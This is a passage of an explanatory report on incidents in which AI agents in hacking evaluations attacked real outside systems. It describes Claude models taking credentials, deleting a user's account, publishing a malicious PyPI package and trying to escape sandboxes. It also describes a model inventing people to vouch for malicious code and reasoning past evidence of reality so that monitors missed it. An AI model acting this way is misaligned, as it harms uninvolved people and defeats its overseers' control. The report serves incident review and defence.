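| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In one run it deleted a user's account |
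| Claude Mythos 5 | Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it | 15 real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it within an hour. One leaked a security company's credentials, which Claude used to enter the company's database |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down during the test, so it scanned about 9,000 others | Claude broke into one company's application and downloaded files |
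| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Claude gained administrator access to a stranger's machine and read one person's personal information |

Opus 4.6 had tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. The model tried to stop seven more times during the run. A working exit might have prevented other harm too. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a way to end the task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

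### What a certificate can tell an agent

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the genuine certificate authorities behind its connections, and it took the correct date, 2026, as a sign that someone had staged the environment.

A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a web address. A program that connects to the address checks the signature and makes the server prove that it has the matching private key.

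A test network's operator can set up a trusted certificate authority, as a credential proxy's operator does, and issue convincing certificates for imitation websites. But an unfamiliar authority doesn't prove that a website is an imitation, because the authority may be newer than the model's training data or belong to a credential proxy that passes requests to the real site.

A model can learn more by comparing the authority's fingerprint, a hash that identifies its certificate, with the published one. Only someone with the authority's private key can issue new certificates in its name, so a live connection that passes this check very probably leads to the real site. The internal research model found that the fingerprints matched but still decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. The date is weaker evidence, but a model should expect a real clock to show a date later than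 its training data.

No certificate can tell an agent whether a site's owner has agreed to an attack.

### How the models responded to signs of reality

In July, when Anthropic had identified three models, it noted that the oldest, Opus 4.7, continued after recognising a real system, while the newest, the internal research model, stopped. It cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better. For its September assessment, Anthropic tested this idea by restarting the models from points in the original runs, sometimes with edited evidence.

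The research model's decision to stop looks largely like luck. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts when restarted from the moment it recognised a real company.

Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether it had permission than on whether the company was real. When it was questioned during the attack, 89% of its answers described the target as a real company, and 75% described its access as authorised. Adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed its behaviour. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of attempts in which it accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read data. An explicit ban from the operator reduced the share to zero.

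Mythos 5 was the most worrying. When separate copies of the model saw each tool result on its own, they judged 79% to come from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly described only about 1% as real. With stronger evidence at the point where it committed to the upload, it said the target might be real in 88% of attempts, up from 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% with or without that evidence. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, though in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

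The edited records couldn't perfectly reproduce the original tests, and Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Operational failure or alignment failure?

Anthropic concluded in July that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models could reasonably mistake real systems for simulations because they had been told there was no internet.

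That argument doesn't apply to Opus 4.7. According to the same July report, the model recognised the company as real in all four runs and didn't stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The false statement about the internet can't explain an attack on a system that the model knew was real. The lack of a stated scope partly explains the attack, but a careful human tester would have asked before continuing.

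The LessWrong post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected that Anthropic was making confident claims about what Claude believed, even though a model's written reasoning can be misleading. Anthropic conceded this in September. It now attributes the models' behaviour to two alignment problems: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning that favours evidence that lets the model continue.

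It still believes that a properly isolated network would have prevented the incidents, which seems right. But a model that stopped would also have prevented them, so calling the failure mainly operational reflects which fix is easier more than what went wrong.

Anthropic's training decisions also mattered, and checking the network wouldn't have corrected them. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other version, which employees found more usable, but now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake.

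### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar problem on 4 August. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, each a distinct step beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

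In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they hadn't escaped from a sandbox. It had also turned off the developers' filters. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The case shows that this behaviour can occur even when the operator knows the network isn't sealed.

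Some of AISI's prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. These errors can't fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs where agents had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people or misusing the connection.

### Why the rates do not carry over to products

AISI's result is 8% of runs, roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's July result of about 0.004%. Both involve some of the same models, so the gap mostly reflects what each organisation counted and how it set up its tests. Anthropic's total includes many kinds of exercise, while AISI's covers one challenge with an open connection. AISI's runs also weren't fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used.

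Neither figure estimates how often a customer's agent would attack someone, because customers rarely ask for a cyberattack and products have safeguards that these tests lacked. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked all three incidents it had reported in July. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that model's actions looked like a normal exercise.

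Some Claude models also tried to get out of their sandbox outside hacking tests. In simulated coding and data tasks that the model couldn't finish inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

In November, Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives agents routine maintenance work in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Mythos 5 misused credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the four newest models. Those models often suspected a test, so they may show less restraint in real work. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) cautions that these rates aren't estimates of everyday behaviour.

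### Testing the boundary before an agent uses it

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on 31 August that the company had paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and moved its riskiest internal ones into stronger sandboxes. When a new classifier detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

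Anthropic also set rules for outside organisations that test unreleased models without the usual filters. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also confirm that the challenge is solvable and have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

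Suppose Ana's team builds a test network with one machine for the agent and two targets. Before each test, every machine could try to contact a server the team owns on the internet. Checking only the agent's machine would miss the route the internal research model took through its targets. The team should also check that the permitted connection to the model's API works, since a broken checking script could otherwise make an open network look sealed. If the network contains a package server, the team has to test whether an agent can make it fetch outside pages, as OpenAI's agents did. The network can change during a run, so monitoring has to continue after the check.

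Prompts must now state the scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access. The instruction still applies if the agent finds a working connection, which would make the claim false. Operators also can't count on an agent believing a false claim. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an OpenClaw agent identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, despite measures to prevent this.

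Instructions still don't replace an enforced boundary. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of attempts when the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. In Siren, written sandbox rules made models leave the sandbox 68% to 96% less often, according to Clubic, but Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

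Monitors can fail too. Anthropic tested one that reviews records after the fact, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive Claude's explanations, so they can't mislead it in the same way. Anthropic says its new real-time monitors catch these behaviours reliably.

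### Independent review

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI also plans to have METR review AISI's own incident.

METR has since published other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR report in November covered Anthropic's use of AI in its own research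 and is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the four incidents as of early December 2026. Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so outsiders can check part of its account.
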